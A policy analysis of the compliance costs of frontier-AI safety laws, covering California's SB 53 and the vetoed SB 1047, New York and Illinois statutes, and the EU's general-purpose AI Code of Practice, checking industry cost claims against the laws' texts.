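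SB 53 is even more lenient, because it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. A company that downloads a frontier model and trains it a little further appears to have no duties under the act, because it didn't do the original training. New York uses the same definition and also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

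### What happens as training gets cheaper

A threshold set in FLOP stays fixed as the price of a FLOP changes. If chips kept becoming about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, the small developer's run would cost $3.8 million after five years instead of $14 million, and the $1.06 million bill would equal 28 per cent of that cost, up from 7.6 per cent. Many more companies could also afford such a run.

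The number of covered models should grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For the 10^26 threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure could range from 10 to 80, depending on investment and the number of developers. The largest companies may well train most of these models.

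The price of reaching the thresholds hasn't clearly fallen so far. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, puts the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. At 2026's higher rental prices, it is about $180 million. Different assumptions may explain part of the gap, but there is no sign yet of many cheap models crossing the thresholds.

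Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at eight to nine months. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 130-fold in five years, enough to match a 10^26 FLOP model with less than 10^24 FLOP. A fixed compute threshold could therefore burden a growing number of small companies and still miss some models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

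A cost condition can protect small companies. SB 1047 would initially have covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. If the price of such a training run had fallen to $37 million, the bill would no longer have applied to it. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, argued that very few start-ups have compute budgets of $100 million, and that those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. The highest paperwork estimate, $1.6 million, would be 1.6 per cent of a $100 million budget.

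Developers could try to make their costs look smaller, though. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million but left out the cost of another model whose outputs helped train V3. The paper recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the duties applying to any developer that exceeds either one. Developers could then no longer avoid the duties by understating the cost of a run above the compute threshold, but a run that really was cheap would also count, which removes the protection SB 1047 offered. The paper would also leave pure safety work out of the total, so that testing a model more carefully would not push a company over a threshold.

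A revenue limit is harder to manipulate, since companies already have to account for their sales. It also keeps working when compute gets cheaper. But it can become outdated too. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on updating all these definitions by 1 January 2027.

### Do several state laws multiply the cost?

*America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Richardson and Tanenblatt, 2026) argues that conflicting state laws are ruining small companies. Its main example is PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and paid more than $344,000 per project. It also describes a hiring tool that has to satisfy different rules in California, Colorado and New York City. These may be real burdens, but they come from laws on particular uses of AI, and neither company trains a frontier model.

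The article also says that compliance adds about 17 per cent to the cost of AI systems, citing only "industry estimates". A 17 per cent figure appeared in a 2021 study for the European Commission. When the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, applied that figure to all AI spending, the study team objected in a reply published by CEPS (2021). Whether or not the article's figure has the same origin, it can't be used as a cost ratio for frontier developers.

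The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are much more alike. Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections modelled on California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Salib predicted in June 2025 that states would find it easier to copy a good law than to write incompatible ones. He expected them to copy New York's bill, but New York rewrote its own law to match California's. Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

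If the three states required completely separate paperwork, the first-year cost for a large developer would triple, from $1.1–1.6 million to $3.3–4.8 million. In practice, little of the work is repeated. Two disclosure statements might take 20 hours each, eight extra copies of the quarterly summaries 10 hours each, and the machine-readable format for Illinois another 40. These guesses add up to 160 hours, or $35,000. The state fees and the Illinois audit cost far more, but the audit isn't repeated work because only Illinois requires it.

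The states' incident deadlines don't conflict, because a company that reports every incident within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, also meets California's 15-day limit. The Illinois act prevents cities in the state from adding their own rules for frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The three states' laws could still diverge. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state's new AI office consider further reporting requirements, and regulators in the three states may interpret the same words differently. All three laws partly address this by accepting compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Illinois can also accept compliance with federal rules on risk mitigation and audits.

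### Can AI do the compliance work?

*Automated Compliance* argues that estimates of future compliance costs are too high if they ignore progress in AI, because AI systems should increasingly be able to run evaluations, attack other models to find weaknesses, draft transparency reports and correspond with regulators. Its two authors agree on this, although they place themselves on opposite sides of the debate about how much to regulate AI.

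Automation would help small developers most, because it reduces fixed costs, which take up a larger share of their spending. In the low testing budget, $1.1 million of the $2.2 million pays for the developer's own staff. If AI did 80 per cent of their work at negligible cost, the cost of testing would fall from 16 to 9 per cent of the cost of the small developer's $14 million training run.

But automated work isn't always cheap. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used computing worth at least $442,000, or 3 per cent of the cost of the same run. The paper also acknowledges that AI agents can't guard a data centre, replace tests that need human participants or shorten a waiting period fixed by law. Security and delay are among the largest costs in the earlier estimates, and automation would leave much of both costs in place.

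The paper mainly proposes an "automatability trigger", which would delay a law until AI can do much of the compliance work at an acceptable price. Its example is a law against the unauthorised export of models that make it much easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen, covering only models trained with more than $10 million of compute. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found a tool that could identify covered models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 per cent. For a model trained with $10 million of compute, the test would cost at most 0.1 per cent of that amount. These figures are only illustrations, and the $10,000 limit applies to the test, not to the security a covered developer would then need.

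A 1 per cent error rate would be extremely hard to prove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a tool misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models, a regulator would need to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and the tool would have to catch every one. Epoch found only 33 models of any kind above 10^25 FLOP. It is also difficult to establish which models are dangerous, since even the $1.9 million laboratory trial with novices was too small to give a clear answer. If the regulator allowed a 10 per cent error rate, it would still need about 29 dangerous models.

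The law might therefore take effect years after the danger it was written for. The paper recognises this risk and says the choice depends on whether legislators worry more about acting too early or too late. A trigger for paperwork would be much easier to use, because a regulator can quickly check whether a report contains the required items. But paperwork is already one of the cheaper duties, so a trigger limited to it would save a small developer much less than one that also covered testing and security.

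## The claims made about SB 1047 in 2024

In the summer of 2024, investors, trade associations and AI companies campaigned against California's SB 1047, and many of them warned that it would be expensive, especially for start-ups. None of the letters and studies discussed here includes a dollar estimate of compliance costs, but they do contain specific claims about the bill that can be checked against its text.

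### What the bill would have required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, reprints most of the bill with the committee's changes. This version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that much computing cost over $100 million at average cloud prices, and any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations. According to the committee, the main threshold was roughly ten times the compute of any model that then existed.

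Before training, a developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that named specific tests. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

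The legislature changed the bill substantially in August. The best account of the changes is Anthropic's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in which the company described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version it had asked for.

| Provision | June text | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division, supervised by a board | No division; the Government Operations Agency received some of its powers |
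| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Action before any harm | Broad powers, in Anthropic's reading | Narrower powers, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Fine-tuned models | A new covered model from 3×10^25 operations | A new covered model from $10 million of fine-tuning |
| Audit | Auditor's certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Audit still compulsory, but the developer could reject its recommendations |
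| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | To be created | Feasibility study only, according to R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* |

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it in September. Senator Scott Wiener summarised the governor's reasons unsympathetically in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*: the bill went too far and yet not far enough, and the risks were urgent but the state should move with caution. Wiener also took the veto message to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He did not mention compliance costs in this summary. Before the vote, however, Newsom had worried about California's position in the industry and warned legislators that over-regulation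 could put the state in "a perilous position", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

### Direct expense

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the most detailed case against the bill. In a letter of 2 August, a16z (2024) called its obligations "expensive and burdensome to comply with, especially for startups". In June, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and its allies predicted "high compliance costs", which they attributed to regulatory uncertainty without estimating the cost of any particular task. They repeated the prediction in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), issued after the August amendments.

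Whether the bill was expensive depends on the size of the company. a16z expected start-ups to hire outside lawyers for the yearly certification. At $1,000 an hour, 1,000 hours of legal work would cost $1 million, or 1 per cent of the cheapest training run the bill covered. The highest paperwork estimate for today's state laws, $1.6 million, would add 1.6 per cent, and an audit at the highest estimate for Illinois, $6.4 million, would add 6.4 per cent. A company barely above the threshold could fairly call the 9 per cent total expensive, although it would be a much smaller share of its whole research budget.

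The security requirement could have cost more than all of this. The June text required protection against "advanced persistent threats", which it defined as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. That description fits state hackers, whom RAND's scale puts at SL4 and SL5. The EU's Code of Practice only requires protection against weaker attackers. The bill softened the duty to protection "appropriate in light of the risks". Critics could still have used this duty to support a high estimate of compliance costs, but a16z mentioned it only as one item in a list.

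Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill envisaged, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. This was an exaggeration, since developers were already testing for dangerous capabilities, but it was partly right. The bill would have required a developer to identify tests that would provide reasonable assurance and describe them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer might have had to create some of those tests itself, and one biology benchmark cost $2.9 million.

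In a public reply to a16z and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, Wiener (2024) pointed out that the large laboratories had already promised to do this testing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the same point and called the requirements "not onerous". If the companies kept their promises, the added cost of testing would have been small. But the bill also required an auditor's certificate and a test protocol that outsiders could replicate, which a promise to test does not include, so it would have added some work even for the most careful developer.

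### Fees for a new state agency

The R Street Institute's June *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* made the clearest claim about fees. It warned that many AI companies would find it "expensive and time consuming" to follow guidance from several sources and to pay the Frontier Model Division's fees. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a general partner at a16z, described the division as a new agency funded by fees and fines on developers.

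The June text allowed fees, including one for submitting a certification, but capped them at the reasonable cost of administering the division's work. The section that set up the division's fund mentioned only fees, not fines. A company that trained no covered model would have had no certification to submit, so most AI companies would probably have paid nothing.

The fee could have been substantial for the few developers that had to pay it. If the division cost $10 million a year, which is a guess, five developers would have paid $2 million each. But the bill covered no model that existed in June 2024, so the division might have had only one or two developers to fund it at first. A single developer would have owed the full $10 million, a tenth of the cost of the cheapest covered run. None of the opponents made this calculation or estimated the division's budget.

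Wiener did not respond to the point about fees in the July letter, but told an audience at Y Combinator that month that he was open to dropping the division, according to The Markup. The August amendments removed it.

### Liability

Y Combinator's letter, as quoted by Wiener, warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". The crime at issue was perjury, which requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about what a model might do would not have been a crime. Even a16z conceded that Wiener was generally correct about this.

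a16z had a better argument about the same clause. An officer had to describe under oath the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, which is a matter of judgment. Lawyers would therefore advise companies to list every conceivable risk, and the certificates would become longer and less informative. This is plausible, and it would have cost more in legal fees than in prison sentences. The August amendments addressed the perjury clause, as CalChamber acknowledged.

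The Chamber also claimed that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could use their models for harm. CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) repeated this claim after the veto. The bill never required a guarantee. The June version required "reasonable assurance", which it explicitly distinguished from full or practical certainty, and the final version required reasonable care.

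The Chamber had a stronger argument about models that other people had modified. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a copy of its model until someone fine-tuned it with 3×10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could ensure the safety of such copies. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour with about 200,000. Someone else could therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction of the threshold amount and leave the original developer responsible for the result. The $10 million limit in the final bill made the boundary clearer but did not solve most of this problem.

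Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, and that under SB 1047 the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But according to the committee's summary of the June text, courts could also act on an imminent risk to public safety. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) read the bill as allowing large penalties even where no harm had occurred. Wiener thus understated developers' legal exposure at that stage, while Y Combinator had exaggerated it.

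The opponents did cite the bill's maximum fines, but nobody estimated how likely a developer was to pay them.

### Start-ups and open models

Midha called the bill a "disastrous regressive tax on AI innovation" because large companies have lawyers and small ones don't. His reasoning is sound if small companies would have had to pay the same fixed costs as large ones.

a16z said they would, because even early-stage start-ups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs. As evidence, it noted that several companies in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to fund the training of their models. But the threshold applied to the computing for a single model, and money raised from investors may also pay for salaries, data and several years of research. Midha asked whether salaries and earlier training runs counted towards the $100 million. They didn't, since the bill counted only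 the market price of the computing that trained the model.

The firm also miscounted the covered models. It listed three existing models above 3×10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these three from scratch, so the threshold for them was 10^26 operations, which none had reached.

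a16z correctly noted that the June text set no dollar limit for fine-tuning. At $2 per H100-hour, however, 3×10^25 operations cost about $42 million, far more than most start-ups would spend on adapting someone else's model. Its further claim that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" contradicts the bill's definition of a developer, which included only those who did the initial training or fine-tuned above the threshold.

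Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly. Many build on models that larger companies publish for free, and Meta argued that developers would release fewer of these if they were responsible for every later use. Because the bill kept the original developer responsible for most modified copies, this is the most convincing of the claims about small companies. The argument doesn't depend on start-ups paying compliance costs, so the $100 million threshold doesn't rebut it.

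Y Combinator went further, saying the shutdown requirement and safety tests could amount to a "de facto ban" on open-source development. Wiener replied that developers only had to be able to shut down models in their own control. a16z disputed this because the definition of a full shutdown included any "covered model" without mentioning control. But the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a "covered model derivative", and the definition included derivatives only if the developer controlled them. The requirement therefore did not apply to a copy on a stranger's computer.

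The Markup reported that Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, expected foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, to overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers now make the best open models anyway. SB 1047 can't have caused their lead, but if Newsom had signed it, that lead would have looked like strong evidence against the bill.

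Wiener said in a reply to Meta that the bill "doesn't cover startups." That was true of nearly all startups in 2024, but the bill did not exempt young companies. Anthropic, then three years old, expected the bill to apply to it.

### Companies leaving California

Google told legislators the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. Y Combinator warned of a "massive incentive" to move innovation elsewhere, and OpenAI (2024) predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state "in search of greater opportunity". OpenAI also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who thought companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California.

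Moving would help a company only if the law stopped applying to it. Wiener said that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. a16z objected that the bill contained no such wording and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. The firm was right that the wording was missing, since the June definition of a developer doesn't mention location, but courts would have had to decide whether the law applied to developers based elsewhere. Lofgren's version avoids this problem, because a company that withheld its model from Californians would have a better case that the law didn't apply to it, though it would also lose its customers in the state.

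The cost of moving makes it unlikely that many developers would leave California over paperwork, though fear of unlimited liability would be a better reason to leave. The average wage in the Californian research industry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic was $215,968 in 2023. If 1,000 employees at that wage each lost a month of work to a move, the lost time would be worth $18 million, more than twice the highest yearly estimate for paperwork and an audit combined.

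Wiener cited as a precedent California's 2018 privacy law, which opponents had said would drive everyone out of the state. a16z cited Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had moved their headquarters to Texas, and Apple, which was building a campus in North Carolina. These examples are weak evidence of how AI developers would respond to SB 1047, because the privacy law imposed different duties and the three companies moved or expanded for reasons unrelated to AI safety rules.

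### The figures in the letters

The campaign against SB 1047 used large numbers, particularly in *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study by Encina Advisors that the California Chamber of Commerce publicised. The study concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industries would close or leave.

| Speaker | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Encina Advisors | $27.4 billion | Investment in AI start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2023 |
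| Encina Advisors | $24.0 billion | Wages in one Californian research industry in 2023 |
| Encina Advisors | $1.86 billion | State income tax from those wages |
| National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) | $159 billion | Venture capital raised by Californian AI start-ups since 2020 |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | $2.6–4.4 trillion a year | Expected economic contribution of generative AI |

All of these measure how much California or the country might lose. To estimate the bill's cost, Encina would have needed to estimate how many companies would leave because of it, and it wrote that quantifying the loss was difficult. Its wage and tax figures cover 3,496 establishments doing research in engineering and the physical and life sciences, most of which had no prospect of training a covered model. The study also reports a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 per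 cent, when it was about 132 per cent. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) repeated the mistake.

The venture capital figure weakens the case that the bill would burden start-ups. In a letter of 6 August, NVCA (2024) said that more than 4,200 start-ups had raised the $159 billion, an average of at most $38 million each. The average start-up had therefore raised less than half of what it would have had to spend on computing for a single covered model. A few companies had raised far more than the average, but those were the ones best able to pay for compliance.

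The same letter warned of an "outsized impact" on small teams and quoted a duty to exclude "hazardous capability", a term that the committee had removed in June. Such errors are partly excusable because the bill kept changing, and a claim that was right in May could be wrong by August. CalChamber later complained that the bill had been a "moving target".

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic expected to be covered by the bill and already followed a similar safety policy, so it had better evidence about the burden than most of the other letter writers. In July, it reported that it had applied this policy to two major product launches. It called the policy "a reasonable burden for companies with the resources to train" a $100 million model, but refused to support the bill as written.

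Anthropic mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. The bill would have let the state judge whether a company's safety protocol was good enough and sue if it was not. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what a good protocol looked like. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's own, and the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic was therefore concerned that officials who had never built frontier models might require the wrong things.

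Anthropic proposed that every company above the $100 million threshold publish a protocol but decide for itself what to put in it. The state would punish dishonesty about the protocol, and a company would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to the harm. Anthropic's letter listed 15 changes, including abolishing the Frontier Model Division and extending the incident deadline to 15 days. Anthropic did not justify any of them by the cost of testing or security. It used the word "burdensome" for rules that might turn out to be useless, which could happen even if each rule was cheap.

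In the August letter, Anthropic said the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". It thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but was "not certain of this". Its remaining doubts were again about the state's powers. Anthropic worried that audits might drift from the main safety issues because the Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for auditors. It also disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm, the identity checks on cloud customers and the short incident deadline. It expected all of these to be manageable if officials used their powers sensibly.

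Neither letter estimates the cost of compliance in dollars, so "reasonable" and "feasible" could mean $1 million or $50 million. The judgment also applies to a company that already had a safety policy, and a competitor without one would have had to spend more.

### What each side stood to gain

a16z had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, including open-source ones, and would have lost money if the bill had harmed them. That interest doesn't make its claims false. But it could have asked those companies what they expected to spend on compliance, and it published no such estimate.

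Google, Meta and OpenAI, which were among the companies most likely to train a covered model, all criticised or opposed the bill. Midha argued that it would help large companies at the expense of small ones, but these three evidently didn't expect the advantage over smaller rivals to outweigh the new duties and legal risks. Meta had a particular reason to worry about liability for modified copies, because people had downloaded its open Llama models more than 300 million times.

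OpenAI mostly argued that Congress rather than the states should regulate frontier models. Wiener responded that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but not to the protocols themselves. If OpenAI had considered the tests too expensive, it would probably have said so.

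Wiener needed votes, so he had an incentive to make the bill sound cheap and narrow. Anthropic stood to gain from a law that made competitors adopt policies like its own, which may have made it more willing to call the burden reasonable. But in July it was still bargaining for a weaker bill, and complaining about expense would have helped its case. Its admission that companies of its size could afford a safety policy is therefore the most credible statement about cost in the 2024 debate, though it is vague.

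### What SB 53 can test

SB 53 enacted the recommendations of a group of experts that Newsom convened after the veto, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The 2025 law is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It requires companies to publish a framework but lets them decide its contents, penalizes misleading statements, and allows 15 days to report most incidents. It leaves out the shared liability after a catastrophe.

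SB 53 is therefore a fair test of whether writing and publishing a framework and reporting incidents cost enough to drive frontier developers out of California. It can also show whether those duties alone make companies stop publishing open models.

SB 53 can't be used to test the claims about liability, because it has no duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing dangerous models. It also doesn't require audits, a shutdown capability or identity checks on cloud customers. California's budget pays for most of the law's administration, so it provides no evidence about fees. It is a poor test of the claims about start-ups as well, since most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Even if every developer stays in California under SB 53, Google's prediction about SB 1047 could still have been right, because SB 1047 had much stronger enforcement.

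## The claims made about the EU rules for general-purpose AI

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no developer ever had to comply with it, but the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect despite similar objections. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes these duties in the most detail. Companies and trade associations criticised the Code heavily, but most of their complaints were not about the cost of complying.

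### What the chapter asks of a developer

The chapter applies only to providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, begin with a safety framework. For each of the main risks, the developer defines capability tiers in advance, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. It also forecasts when its models will reach the next tier. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, receives an unredacted copy of the framework.

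Next, the developer identifies the model's risks. It must always include four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

It then evaluates the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be as simple as the word "moderate". The evaluations are more demanding, because testers have to get as much out of the model as the criminals in the scenario could. They may need to fine-tune the model, give it tools or test a version with few safeguards. They also need relevant expertise and enough computing power to repeat long runs.

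If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back. The developer defines "acceptable" itself. The chapter suggests safeguards such as filters, refusal training and gradual release, but doesn't require any of them.

The security commitment is much more specific. It describes outside attackers as roughly ten professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. It lists 25 objectives, such as keeping a register of every copy of the weights and checking the backgrounds of staff with access to them. A developer can replace most of the listed measures with equivalents. The developer does not have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, so the duty may lapse for older models as open ones improve.

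The developer must give the AI Office a model report by launch that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report includes the evaluation results, at least five random samples from each relevant test and an outline of the developer's plans for the next six months. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version first. The chapter doesn't make the developer wait for approval, so the paperwork itself need not delay a launch.

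Independent evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk. If the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. It must give the evaluators adequate access, time and other resources. After launch, it must give outside researchers free access to the model.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, could still miss the two-day deadline.

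### Which steps recur

| Step | How often |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Written once; assessed at least every 12 months |
| Light, often automated tests | At points the developer chooses, before and after release |
| Full risk assessment, including outside evaluation | Before each new model's launch, again if a change undermines the case that the model is safe, and at least every six months for the company's most capable models |
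| Model report | For each new model; updated at least every six months for the company's most capable models |
| Security | Continuous, until the developer publishes or deletes the weights |
| Incident reports | A first report, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

A developer can skip the six-monthly assessment if the model hasn't changed since its last report, or if a more capable model will launch within a month. It can also reuse any parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

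A developer has much less work to do on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and create no materially different scenario for harm. It then needs no outside evaluation or six-monthly update. A smaller version of an existing model may qualify, but a company's most capable new model rarely will.

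N in the cost-ratio formula should therefore count full assessments instead of releases. If a developer releases five models, two of which qualify as similarly safe, and substantially upgrades an older one, it has four full assessments to pay for, plus any six-monthly ones.

### Expense, uncertainty, copyright and scope

CCIA made the clearest complaint about expense, saying in July 2025 that the Code imposed a disproportionate burden on AI providers. Its cost estimate covers all EU digital rules together, so it can't show whether the Code's burden is disproportionate.

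Legal uncertainty was a more common complaint. A week before the Code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter objecting to unclear and overlapping rules and asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, gave legal uncertainty as one reason Meta would not sign the Code.

This complaint has some merit. The chapter relies heavily on the word "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. That definition gives a company's lawyers little guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of a single commitment, on who in a company is responsible for risk. It focuses on the measure that defines those responsibilities because "the need for clarification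 is greatest here". The Commission published it in October 2026, when developers had been under the duties for almost 15 months. A company that had already appointed a risk committee and an internal auditor may have to pay for the work again if it guessed wrong about what the measure requires.

The Code covers copyright in a separate chapter, so complaints about that chapter are not evidence of what safety costs. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, worried that the Code departed from EU copyright law and could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. His concern about trade secrets is reasonable because the AI Office receives model reports without commercial redactions, although the Act requires it to keep them confidential.

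Kaplan also objected that the Code went far beyond the scope of the Act. The chapter includes board committees, staff surveys and independent evaluators, none of which Article 55 mentions. But the Code is voluntary, and some of these items are only examples or ways to show compliance. A developer that thinks they exceed the law can comply with the Act in another way.

The experts who led the drafting wrote the chapter for about five to 15 providers, and they warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. If the threshold stays the same, developers far behind the frontier will have to follow procedures written for the leading companies. The experts asked the Commission to update the threshold or let companies contest it quickly. The chapter also lets small companies submit less detailed model reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

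### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies with no model near the threshold for systemic risk.

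A better measure of support is how many developers of the largest models signed. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 had 12 developers with a model probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Four of them signed in full: Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco, Inflection and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Some of these seven may have no such model on the European market, and so had no reason to sign.

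The companies had different reasons for signing the Code. Anthropic said the Code's frameworks built on its own safety policy. Google signed despite its reservations. Mistral asked for a pause in the whole Act and then signed the Code the same month, so its objection to the timetable evidently didn't stop it from accepting these duties.

xAI's decision is the most informative about cost. As Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, it accepted the chapter for the most advanced models. It called the copyright provisions overreach and said other parts of the rules would harm innovation. The safety chapter is almost certainly the most expensive of the three, because it requires evaluations and security. If the cost of safety work had been xAI's main concern, it would have been odd to sign that chapter and refuse the other two.

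Signing also lets companies show compliance with the Act by following the Code. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta didn't sign despite the pressure, but the pressure makes a signature weak evidence that a company considered the Code cheap to follow.

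Meta refused to sign the Code, but the European Commission requires non-signatories to show compliance by other means. Refusing therefore saves Meta money only if its own method costs less than the Code's. That method may cost more, because Meta has to persuade the Commission that it is adequate.

### How much of this developers already did

Two sources seem to disagree about how much the chapter adds to what companies already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found passages in companies' published policies that matched measures in a draft of the chapter, which suggests that much of the work was familiar. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged in 2025 that the final chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

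CSET relied on earlier assessments of AI companies. One set of assessments found that almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept. Another report found that fewer than half of the firms it reviewed described substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. These findings cover companies with very different practices, so they can't show how much the chapter adds to what the most careful companies already do.

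Both sources can be right because one company's practice is enough to set a precedent for a measure, while a signatory has to follow every measure. Suppose 12 companies each follow ten of 20 measures, but choose different ones. On average, six companies follow each measure, but every company still has ten more to adopt. Campos observed a similar pattern among real companies.

A published passage can also cover the same subject as a measure without meeting the measure's standard. Prović (2025) says in *From Code to Compliance* that the Code's version of a framework resembles the policies OpenAI and Anthropic already had, but is more specific and requires risk thresholds to be set in advance. Prović works at the AI Office, but readers can easily check the comparison against the text.

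The next table compares the main parts of the chapter with the practices of the largest developers.

| Part of the chapter | Existing practice | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published safety policies | Tiers set in advance, forecasts and a yearly assessment |
| Risk identification | Mostly biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Manipulation, written scenarios and a search for other risks |
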